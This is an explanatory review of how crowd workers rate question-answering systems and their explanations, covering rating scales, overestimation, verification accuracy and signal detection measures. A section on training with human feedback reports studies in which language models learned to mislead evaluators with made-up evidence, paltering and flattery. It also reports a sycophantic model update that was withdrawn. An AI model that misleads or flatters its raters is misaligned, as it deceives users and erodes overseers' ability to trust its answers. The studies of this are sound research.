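# How crowd workers rate question-answering systems that explain their answers: correctness, helpfulness and understanding

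## The rating task and the three questions it asks

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Some systems also return material to support the answer, such as a sentence from an encyclopedia, a few highlighted words or a short paragraph. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) calls this explainable question answering, in which the system gives both an answer and an explanation that lets the user understand why it selected that answer. In practice, "explanation" covers whatever the system displays for that purpose, even if it explains very little.

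Developers usually score explanations automatically. A script counts how many of the sentences the system picked also appear in a list a person made beforehand, and the count feeds into a leaderboard. This overlap doesn't directly show how explanations affect readers, so some researchers ask people whether the answer is correct, whether the explanation helps them decide if it is correct, and whether it helps them understand how the system reached it. The raters are often crowd workers, members of the public who do short paid tasks online.

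### What an explanation can look like

Highlighting is probably the simplest form of explanation. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates it with a program that judges the mood of a film review. Given "I like this movie", the program outputs "positive" and shades each word by how much it counted towards that result, with "like" shaded more than "movie". The reader can see which words mattered but has to work out why.

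Other systems explain an answer by selecting whole sentences from a text. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. The answer is 900,000 km², and the explanation is two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A quotation in a written answer serves much the same purpose. An assistant could give the figure in its own words and quote the line about the Kalahari's area underneath, with a link.

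In a free-text explanation, the system writes the support for its answer itself. In one of Schuff and colleagues' examples, a system is told that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and has to judge whether a man is touching a truck. It answers yes and explains that leaning over the truck implies touching it. A reasoning trace is longer and contains the text a model produces on its way to an answer. For Ghanzi, it might state that the town is in the Kalahari and that the Kalahari covers 900,000 km², so the answer is 900,000 km². Schuff tested an older, related kind of explanation, which showed users the model's first answer and the later ones that replaced it.

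Schuff also distinguishes an explanation in the strict sense, which helps an observer understand the cause of a decision, from a justification, which mainly gives evidence that the decision is right. The two Kalahari sentences are mainly a justification. They support the answer of 900,000 km² well, and would support it equally well if the program had found the number some other way. Schuff calls both kinds explanations to be consistent with related work, which is the usual practice. But the difference reappears in the rating task, where one statement is about evidence and another is about how the model works.

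### HotpotQA, the source of the questions

Schuff, Adel and colleagues took their questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) created the dataset in *HotpotQA* to collect questions that a system cannot answer from a single article. They showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two articles, one of which linked to the other, and asked for a question that needed both. For a smaller share of the questions, they paired two things of the same kind and asked for a comparison, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams.

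One worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone gives his name, Andrew Wood, but not his earlier band. According to the paragraph on another album, *Return to Olympus*, Wood was the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, here five out of eight. Yang and colleagues call these sentences supporting facts.

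The answer stored with each question in the dataset is called the gold answer. Researchers treat it as true when they score a system or a rater, but it comes from a crowd worker and can be wrong. The marked sentences serve as the reference for explanations. In the version of the task that Schuff, Adel and colleagues used, a system receives the question and ten paragraphs: the two that the worker saw and eight distractors found by a word-matching search. It must return an answer (yes, no or a stretch of text from the paragraphs) and the sentences that support it.

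Some questions don't need several facts, contrary to the design. Yang and colleagues set apart 18,089 training questions that mostly need only one paragraph. They also checked the harder development set by hand and estimated that 92% of its questions need several facts.

HotpotQA dates from 2018 but is still used in research: *KGCaRe* (2026) reports tests on 500 of its development questions. Its explanations are pairs of Wikipedia sentences, which few of the question-answering systems people use now provide. Most write free text or cite web pages. This difference matters when interpreting ratings of HotpotQA explanations, because the raters saw short sentences copied from a real article. Such sentences can be irrelevant or incomplete. A paragraph written by a model can also contain claims that appear in no source, and a rater who sees only the paragraph is unlikely to notice.

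### One screen of the task

A crowdsourcing platform is an online marketplace where researchers post small tasks and registered workers complete them from home for a small payment. Schuff, Adel and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*, the platform opened in 2005 and its tasks generally paid a few cents each. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as its permanent closing date, so a new study has to recruit elsewhere, for instance through Prolific. The rating screen is an ordinary web form that doesn't depend on Amazon.

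Schuff and colleagues hired 75 workers in the United States to rate fifteen systems. Ten were real entries on the HotpotQA leaderboard, and the researchers constructed the other five from gold and random material. The study used a between-subjects design, so each worker saw the output of only one system, for 25 questions in random order. In a within-subjects design, every worker would have rated all fifteen. That allows direct comparison, but people tire, and what they have seen from one system affects how they rate the next. Workers in this study had no second system to compare with, so they chose a rating out of 7 by their own standards.

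At the top of each screen, the researchers tell workers that they need not look for the correct answer on the internet and ask them to "only use the system explanation". On the screen that Schuff and colleagues reproduce, the question is "Like cereal, Horilka is made from?" (horilka is a Ukrainian spirit) and the system's answer is "distilled from grain". The explanation has two sentences, each under the title of its Wikipedia article. Under "Horilka", the worker reads that producers usually distil the drink from grain, mostly wheat or rye, but in rare cases also from potatoes, honey or sugar beets. The sentence under "Cereal" defines it as a grass that people cultivate for the edible parts of its grain.

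Below this the worker rates three statements.

| Statement | Scale | Name of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is correct." | two points: incorrect, correct | correctness rating |
| "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | helpfulness rating |
| "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | understanding rating |

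Schuff and colleagues call the helpfulness rating "explanation utility" and the understanding rating "explanation consistency". "Helpfulness" and "understanding" are closer to what the worker reads.

The two seven-point items use a Likert scale, on which respondents mark how far they agree with a statement. Researchers use such scales for things they can't measure directly, such as trust. A 6 means more agreement than a 5, but researchers have long disputed whether the steps are equal in size. The correctness item offers only two choices, so a worker who is only 60% sure still has to pick one, and the data then contain no trace of the doubt.

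Small changes in wording change what a worker is rating. In another study, Schuff asked workers to rate their agreement with "I understand how the system came up with its answer" on a five-point scale. A worker could agree because the question was easy and the route to the answer obvious, regardless of the explanation. With the wording on the Horilka screen, a high rating is warranted only if the explanation contributed to the worker's understanding. The helpfulness item in the other study was about whether the system's answer enables the user to give the correct answer, so an answer with no explanation could get the top rating.

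### Why the three ratings can differ

In the Horilka item, the words "distilled from grain" appear in the explanation right next to the name of the drink, so most workers would presumably click "correct" and rate helpfulness high. But someone who grew up in Kyiv may already know what horilka is made from. She could click "correct" and disagree that the explanation helped her decide, because she had decided before she read it. A stricter worker might mark the answer incorrect because "Made from distilled from grain" is ungrammatical and the definition of cereal describes a plant, not anything made from one. He could still give the explanation a 7 for helping him reach that verdict.

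It is harder to tell how the model came up with its answer. It may have matched "grain" in the sentence about horilka with "grain" in the sentence about cereal, as the screen suggests. It could just as well have copied a phrase from the horilka sentence and listed the other one only because the word "cereal" appears in the question. In their 2020 paper, Schuff and colleagues call a fact "silent" if the model used it but left it out of the explanation, and "unused" if the model listed it although it has no relation to the predicted answer. A worker cannot identify an unused fact for certain, and can at best suspect a silent one when the answer appears nowhere in the explanation.

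Schuff and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the system is replaced by one that reaches its decisions in another way, while the explanation stays the same. If the answer also stays the same, the worker sees the same screen and has no reason to change any of the ratings. Yet an explanation that correctly described the old system may be false of the new one. The understanding rating can therefore show whether the worker formed an idea of how the model works, but not whether that idea is true.

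The ratings can differ even more if the item is changed. Suppose the system had answered "milk" and shown the same two sentences. The answer is wrong, and the explanation helps the worker greatly in finding that out but gives no idea where the answer came from. Or suppose the system had answered "potatoes" and shown only a fragment about horilka from potatoes, without the word "exceptionally" and without the cereal sentence. The worker can see where the answer seems to come from, may well feel helped, and accepts a wrong answer. The second case is worrying because the explanation would get high ratings for both helpfulness and understanding even though the answer is wrong.

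### Asking people and measuring what they do

The helpfulness and understanding ratings are self-reports, in which workers state what an explanation did for them. Behavioural measures record what people do when they have the explanation. To measure helpfulness this way, a researcher can show explanations to one group of workers but not to another, and compare the groups' verification accuracy, the share of answers each group rightly accepts or rejects. To measure understanding, the researcher can let people study some explanations and then ask them to predict the system's output on new questions. Researchers call success at this task simulatability. Schuff and colleagues also separate the two types in their list of possible measures. They class how often a user accepts the system's decision as behavioural, and trust, perceived usefulness and felt understanding as self-reports.

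The correctness rating is partly an opinion and partly a test of the worker's judgment. The worker gives an opinion about horilka, and a researcher can compare it with the gold answer to see whether the worker was right. The "helps me" rating has no such reference value. To find out whether an explanation helped workers as much as they think, researchers have to compare how workers do with and without it.

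Schuff and colleagues also recorded how long workers took on each question. This behavioural measure is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A worker who spends a long time on the Horilka screen may be checking the two sentences carefully or may be confused by the definition of cereal. A worker who finishes quickly may have found the explanation clear or may have ignored it.

Schuff and colleagues argue that developers need to know both how people behave and how they rate an explanation, because people will not use an explanation they dislike, even one that improves their decisions. That seems right, but a paid rating task is a rather indirect way to learn what people would choose to use, because each worker in a between-subjects study is given one system and cannot choose another.

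## Is the answer correct? What a correctness rating measures

The correctness rating records whether a worker believes an answer is correct. The researcher has to determine separately whether it is. The two are easy to confuse because both end up as a percentage of answers that somebody called correct, but only the researcher's percentage measures how accurate the system is.

### Answers that match in meaning but not in wording

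The strictest comparison is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it has the same words as the gold answer. In the 2020 study by Schuff and colleagues, one gold answer was "Firth of Clyde", an inlet on the west coast of Scotland. The answer "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" fails exact match, though hardly anyone would call it wrong.

F1, the score in the title of their paper, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the gold answer (here three out of four), with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced (here all three). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

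F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 1) / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

This scoring can rank a wrong answer above an arguably acceptable one. "Firth of Forth", an inlet on the opposite coast, is plainly wrong but gets 0.67 because it shares two words out of three with the gold answer. "Clyde" on its own, which a lenient reader might accept, gets 0.5. No cut-off can therefore accept "Clyde" and reject "Firth of Forth".

The choice of score also changes how accurate a system looks. A 2019 model by Peng Qi and colleagues scores 49.5% by exact match and 63.8% by F1 on the HotpotQA development questions. For their user study, Schuff and colleagues instead judged by hand whether each answer was equivalent to the gold answer. This is manageable with 25 questions, but it makes the result depend on how lenient they were. If they had been stricter about "Scotland", the system's accuracy would have been lower, and every rater who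 accepted that answer would have been counted as wrong instead of right. It is safer to settle such cases before looking at the raters' verdicts.

If the gold answer is wrong and the system's answer matches it, a worker who recognizes the error will reject the system's answer, and the analysis will count her correct rating as a mistake.

### Four kinds of verdict

Once the researcher has decided which answers are right, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

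| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rater accepts it | true acceptance (TA) | false acceptance (FA) |
| The rater rejects it | false rejection (FR) | true rejection (TR) |

Researchers call false acceptances over-reliance. Schuff and colleagues call them false positives and single them out because they can be dangerous when safety is at stake. False rejections are also a problem, since a person who rejects a correct answer gains nothing from the system.

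Let N be the total number of verdicts. The acceptance rate is the share that raters accept, and the true accuracy is the share that is right:

acceptance rate = (TA + FA) / N

true accuracy = (TA + FR) / N

Schuff and colleagues call the difference between the two overestimation. The true acceptances cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

overestimation = (FA − FR) / N

Overestimation is positive when people think the system is more accurate than it is, and negative when they think it is less accurate. It doesn't measure how many mistakes raters make, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and raters accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. They have accepted 70 answers, the same as the number of right answers, so overestimation is zero. But they have misjudged 20 answers, by rejecting 10 right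 ones and accepting 10 wrong ones.

Verification accuracy is (TA + TR) / N, or 80% in this example, but someone who clicked "correct" every time without reading would get 70%. Reporting both overestimation and verification accuracy is better than reporting either alone, because together they determine how often each kind of mistake occurs. If m is the share of mistaken verdicts and o is the overestimation, false acceptances make up (m + o) / 2 of all verdicts and false rejections make up (m − o) / 2.

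The false acceptance rate also depends on the denominator. The 10 false acceptances are 10% of all verdicts but a third of the verdicts on wrong answers. If the same raters judged a better system, with 97 right answers out of 100, and still accepted a third of the wrong ones, false acceptances would fall to 1% of all verdicts, although the raters would be no better at spotting errors. The rate among wrong answers is therefore more useful for comparing systems of different accuracy, but estimating it requires a fair number of wrong answers, and an accurate system produces few.

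### What Schuff and colleagues found in 2020

Forty people took part in the study, 16 women and 24 men, with a mean age of 26.6 years and a standard deviation of 3.4. The researchers don't state how they recruited them, so it's unclear whether the participants were crowd workers. Such a narrow spread of ages seems more typical of a university or an office than of a crowdsourcing platform.

Each participant saw the output of one system for the same 25 HotpotQA questions in random order. There were four conditions:

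- Qi's model served as the existing system.
- A new model called Select & Forget first picked the sentences it treated as relevant, and then had to answer from those sentences alone.
- A regularised model was Qi's model with an extra penalty during training, meant to tie the answer more closely to the explanation.
- In the gold condition, participants saw the gold answers with the gold sentences.

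For each question, participants said whether they thought the system's answer was correct and how confident they were. The form also asked, "Did you know the answer without the system's answer or explanations?" The researchers dropped every response where the participant said yes. This removes responses from people like the worker from Kyiv, who can judge the answer without reading anything. But it relies on self-report, and people who have just read an answer may feel that they knew it all along. The researchers also dropped responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes. In total, they discarded 12.1% of the responses (121 out of 1,000).

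The next table gives the results, with changes relative to Qi's model. Schuff and colleagues don't report a figure for false rejections among their main results, but the formulas above give one.

| Condition | Change in correct verdicts | Change in false acceptances | Change in false rejections (calculated) | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi's model | – | – | – | +2.93 |
| Regularised model | +10.79 | −6.43 | −4.36 | +0.87 |
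| Select & Forget | +9.17 | −9.25 | +0.08 | −6.40 |

The published figures agree to within a hundredth if read as percentage points of all verdicts. Both new models led to roughly ten points more correct verdicts, but the calculated column shows that the gains came from different changes. With Select & Forget, the whole gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. With the regularised model, people made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Schuff and colleagues suggest that underestimation can be preferable to overestimation in high-risk settings such as medicine, which would favour Select & Forget. For everyday questions, the regularised model seems the better choice.

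In the gold condition every answer is correct, so workers can err only by rejecting one. The researchers use this condition as an upper bound.

Each condition had only about ten people, and Schuff and colleagues report no significance test for the differences. The systems also gave different answers to the 25 questions. If one system had fewer wrong answers, its users had fewer chances to accept one, regardless of the explanations. The researchers make a similar point when they note that a more accurate system leaves more room for underestimation. On the full development set, Select & Forget was slightly less accurate than Qi's model (46.1% against 49.5% by exact match), so having fewer wrong answers probably doesn't explain its result, but accuracy on the 25 questions could easily differ from accuracy on the full set.

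They also checked whether a developer could have predicted the false acceptances from the usual scores. Qi's model had both the highest answer F1 and the most false acceptances, the regularised model came second on both, and Select & Forget came last on both. A developer choosing by F1 would therefore have picked the model whose users accepted the most wrong answers, whereas the researchers' two new scores, FARM and LocA, favoured models with fewer false acceptances. This is suggestive, but two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six, and the top two models differed by only 0.2 points of F1.

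The confidence question captures some of the doubt that a yes-or-no rating leaves out. Participants mostly took less time the more confident they said they were, but those who strongly disagreed that they were confident were also quick. Schuff and colleagues think these participants may have found no connection between the answer and the explanation, and so had nothing to work through.

### Answers that are partly right

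The four cells assume that an answer is either right or wrong, but some answers are partly right. "Wheat" is a partly right answer to the question about horilka, because producers use wheat but also other grains. Longer answers are often partly right too, since an answer can leave out half of what the reader needs without saying anything false.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked about correctness and completeness separately. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a news article, a question about it and an answer from one of three language models or a human expert. The questions, such as why a country was now liberalising its bank laws, needed more than a name or a date as an answer. For correctness, the workers marked whether the information in the answer was faithful to the article. For completeness, they chose between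 "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all", and wrote down their reasons. Eight workers produced 12,600 annotations, with five of them judging each answer.

"Correct" here means faithful to the article, which is narrower than its meaning with a gold answer. A true statement doesn't count as correct if the article doesn't contain it. The workers marked 70% of the answers as correct, and Wadhwa and colleagues found that the rest came from questions the article couldn't answer, where the model made up an answer instead of indicating that the article had none. The correctness item therefore mostly measured whether the model had made up an answer, and the completeness item covered everything else.

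Of the completeness labels, 67% were "complete", 11% "missing minor", 4% "missing major" and 18% "missing all". Workers labelled GPT-4's answers "complete" more often (81%) than the human experts' answers (70%).

A system's accuracy depends on which answers the researcher counts as correct. Suppose these shares described 100 answers whose completeness was known. True accuracy would be 67% under a strict rule that counts only complete answers, and 78% under a lenient rule that also counts answers missing a minor detail. If raters who could only accept or reject each answer accepted 78, the same ratings would overestimate accuracy by 11 points under the strict rule and not at all under the lenient one. The researcher should choose the rule in advance and put it in the instructions, so that all raters apply the same one.

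Workers will still disagree. When Wadhwa and colleagues reduced the four labels to "complete" and "not complete", agreement between workers was 0.33 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had selected the workers carefully and found their written reasons to be good, so they attributed most of the disagreement to real differences of opinion. In one case, workers noticed that the same passage was missing, about sherpas who might not return, but disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor.

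A finer scale helps a little. Three experts used the workers' labels and reasons to place 145 judgements on a scale from 0 to 100, following written rules for deducting points. Pairs of experts differed by only 4 to 6 points on average for "missing minor" judgements but by 13 to 22 for "missing major", so people can more or less agree on how much to deduct for a small omission, but not for a large one. For a rating task with long answers, it seems best to ask about completeness separately and use "The answer is correct" only to judge whether the answer contains false statements.

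### Long answers and a confident tone

A HotpotQA answer is a few words long, but a whole paragraph can contain many claims to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowd workers find errors in paragraph-length texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions, such as how to make sloe gin, all written by language models of that year. Workers from Prolific marked whether each text contained certain kinds of error. For factual errors, they were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google.

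In one experiment the researchers gave the models an extra instruction, hidden from the workers, to either sound cautious and uncertain or write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The tone might also change how many errors the texts contained, so the researchers checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. They excluded refusals, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

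| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to workers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

Workers reported fewer errors as the texts became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The last column again shows overestimation, which is the share of texts that workers judged free of factual errors minus the share that really were. Any accurate texts that workers marked as containing errors would lower this figure, so it gives only a minimum for the errors they missed.

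The expert column covers only about 60 texts in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three texts. The experts were Hosking and colleagues themselves, who had proposed the hypothesis and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. But even if assertive texts contain no more errors than ordinary ones, the workers marked half as many errors in them. The cautious texts did have fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complicated vocabulary affected the workers much less. They reported factual errors in 5.1% of the texts in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language.

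In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a proper response with one written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower over 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though being shown under the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less accurate. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then influences their answers to specific questions. If so, a messy explanation shown alongside a right answer could probably lower the answer's correctness rating.

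Knowing where a text came from can also affect how people judge it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) is a study of how people and language models judge arguments that contain logical fallacies. Labels naming a human or an AI source swayed people's judgements more than the models' judgements. People's confidence stayed about the same regardless of the label or whether the argument contained a fallacy. Asking raters how sure they are may therefore not reveal which verdicts to distrust.

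### When approval becomes the training target

Developers often use people's ratings to train the system itself, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings of the system's answers and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Then they adjust the system so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training can make the system produce more of them.

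Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave a model a long story and a question with two possible answers, and it chose one and wrote an argument for it. They then hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in that time. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

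The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one specific to this task and one based on general preferences expressed by users of a public chatbot comparison site. With the task-specific reward model, approval of the model's answers rose by 6 points, while the share of right answers barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so they went from slightly better than chance (50%) to worse. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the general reward model, the error rate rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%, but the share of wrong answers accepted rose by about as much, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

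Wen and colleagues computed the false-acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This avoids the problem in the 2020 study, where one system may have had fewer wrong answers for people to accept. Evaluators' mistakes also increased more than their approvals did. If accuracy stayed level under the task-specific reward model, then by the formulas above, false acceptances rose by about 11 percentage points of all verdicts and false rejections by about 5. The evaluators would then also have become worse at recognising right answers.

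The arguments show how this happened. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which is easy to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up better evidence for wrong answers. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer backed by made-up figures and commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

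Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the training part of this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through the code and found that the reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good, not right answers as such. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way will presumably learn to sound right, because it usually can't find the right answer and is rewarded for sounding right.

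Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and replaced the original language model with a newer one that could take in longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%. Wen and colleagues have replied that limited information is part of any realistic setup, because human judges don't have time to read everything either. That describes their evaluators fairly, but their paper didn't mention that the reward model lacked the story, and it presented the training as standard practice.

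Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they tested only one of the three training setups, leaving out the one about programming. Their objection therefore has little effect on the finding that educated, paid people did worse than random guessing when they had three minutes to check persuasive arguments for wrong answers. It is much less clear that ordinary training produces a model that argues like this. Wen and colleagues' own comparison also supports this doubt. When they rewarded the model for true correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

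Other work suggests the general worry is justified, though the size of the effect is unknown. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction score after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the same training made the model more likely to use empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). A correctness rating can miss paltering, because a rater who checks each statement will find nothing wrong.

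Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in real products when companies trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

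## Does the explanation help people decide? Felt and measured helpfulness

The helpfulness rating records felt helpfulness, which is how much workers think the explanation helped them. Measured helpfulness is verification accuracy with the explanation minus verification accuracy without it. Calculating it requires a no-explanation baseline, in which comparable people judge the same answers without seeing an explanation.

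The 2020 study by Schuff and colleagues had no such baseline, because all of its participants saw explanations. Its results indicate which explanations went with more correct verdicts, but not whether any explanation was better than none.

It's best to calculate measured helpfulness separately for right and wrong answers, because a single accuracy figure can hide opposite effects on the two. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right answers that workers accept from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%. The explanation has helped by 20 percentage points on right answers and done 20 points of harm on wrong ones.

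Schuff and colleagues call the rating "utility". This can be confusing because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the same word for whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as deciding more accurately.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a faint tone was present in noise. The theory separates how well people tell the two cases apart (sensitivity) from how inclined they are to say yes (response bias).

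In the rating task, workers say yes to accept an answer. Suppose each screen gives a worker a weaker or stronger impression that the answer is right, and the worker accepts it when that impression passes some threshold. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but there is a lot of overlap with wrong ones. An explanation that contains real evidence widens the gap between impressions of right and wrong answers. An explanation that only looks reassuring strengthens all impressions, so the worker accepts more right and wrong answers, just as they would with a lower threshold.

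The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). If R is the share of right answers that people accept and W is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1). A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The threshold, c, is −[z(R) + z(W)] / 2. It is zero for someone with no leaning either way and negative for someone who leans towards accepting.

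The example above then works out as follows.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (R) | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (W) | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if 80% are right | 60% | 72% |
| Accuracy if 20% are right | 60% | 48% |

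With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the workers gain ten correct verdicts on the right answers and lose ten on the wrong ones, so a researcher would report that the explanation made no difference. With 80 right and 20 wrong, they gain 16 and lose four, and the researcher would report that it raised accuracy by 12 points. With only 20 right, the researcher would report that it lowered accuracy. The explanation and the workers' behaviour are the same in all three cases.

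With the explanation, the workers accept more answers but are hardly any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. R and W are 20 points apart with or without it, and the small rise in d′ comes from the shape of the bell curve. When 80% of the answers are right, accepting more of them makes the workers' decisions more accurate, but a worker who accepted everything without reading would do better still and be correct 80% of the time.

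### Choosing the mix of right and wrong answers

If p is the share of right answers in the study, an explanation changes accuracy by

p × (change in R) − (1 − p) × (change in W)

When p is one half, equal rises in R and W cancel out, so accuracy changes only if the gap between R and W changes. This is the main reason to use equal numbers of right and wrong answers when testing whether an explanation helps people tell them apart. An equal split also gives the researcher as many verdicts for estimating W as for R. If the system is accurate, the researcher has to select wrong answers deliberately to reach that split.

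The drawback is that a system that is wrong half the time is much worse than most systems people would choose to use. A researcher who reports R and W can partly correct for this. For a system that is right 90% of the time, expected accuracy is 0.9 × R + 0.1 × (1 − W), whatever the mix of right and wrong answers in the study. But this assumes people would behave the same way with the better system, which is probably not quite true. Someone who hasn't seen a wrong answer for an hour is likely to check less carefully, so I would treat the result as a rough estimate.

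What raters know about the mix of right and wrong answers also matters. If they expect a good system and half its answers are wrong, they will accept some wrong answers because of that expectation and not because of the explanation. Telling them the true rate should reduce this effect, but the next study shows that it doesn't remove it.

### Highlights and short texts next to a passage

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested explanations that link the words of a question to the words of a passage. For a question about how many seats the University of Michigan stadium has, the explanation is the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601", with marks showing that "Its" and "university of michigan stadium" refer to the same thing. If the two phrases referred to different things, the reader would have a reason to reject the answer.

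The researchers recruited 354 raters in the United States, all native English speakers, and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw a question, a passage and a highlighted answer. One group saw nothing else, another also saw the answer's sentence highlighted, and the third saw both that sentence and the matching phrases highlighted. The researchers created these explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way. Raters judged about 41 answers each on average, from a set of 50 right and 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers were real mistakes by a question-answering model. To keep the task hard, the researchers took the right answers from questions where the passage contained an answer but the model's confidence was too low for it to give one.

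| Highlighting | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Verification accuracy | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | 55.4% | 67.5% | 1.17 |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 52.9% | 69.7% | 1.36 |
| Answer, sentence and matching phrases | 90.6% | 50.3% | 70.2% | 1.31 |

The full explanation raised accuracy by 2.7 points, almost entirely because raters accepted fewer wrong answers. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between raters and between questions, it multiplied the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by about 1.3, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the highlighted sentence alone was weaker. The model also estimated a significant drop in accuracy on right answers with the full explanation, which is odd because the raw percentages are level.

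Which explanation was best depends on the measure. The full explanation has the higher accuracy, but the highlighted sentence has a slightly higher d′ (1.36 versus 1.31) because raters accepted more right answers when they saw it. These d′ values come from percentages pooled over all raters, so the small difference is only weak evidence that the highlighted sentence works better. It seems safest to conclude that most of the benefit came from pointing raters to the sentence.

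The effect is small compared with raters' bias toward marking answers correct. Lamm and colleagues told raters that the system was wrong about half the time, but the raters still marked roughly 71% of its answers correct.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared more kinds of explanation and found no clear benefit from any of them. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear word for word in a short text. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer in the text was "Khagan", but the system answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The 136 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged four right and four wrong answers with the text in front of them, but did not know that half were wrong.

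Some participants saw highlighted words in the text. Two automatic methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, scored how much each word contributed to the model's answer, and the researchers highlighted the top 15. Other highlights came from people who had explained their own answers, and a control version highlighted only the answer. The remaining participants read either a short explanation written by a person or ChatGPT, or a supporting sentence from the text. The researchers told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Participants believed everything came from an AI.

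| Explanation | Correct verdicts | Difference from no explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 95 of 120 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | +1.7 |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | −6.7 |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 | −7.3 |
| Answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | −7.5 |
| No written explanation | 87 of 120 | – |
| Written by a person | 92 of 120 | +4.2 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 81 of 120 | −5.0 |
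| Sentence from the text | 81 of 120 | −5.0 |

Five of the seven explanations did worse than no explanation, and the best highlights beat no highlights by two verdicts. None of the differences were significant, but each condition had only 15 or 16 people. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to find or rule out the modest effects that are typical in this field.

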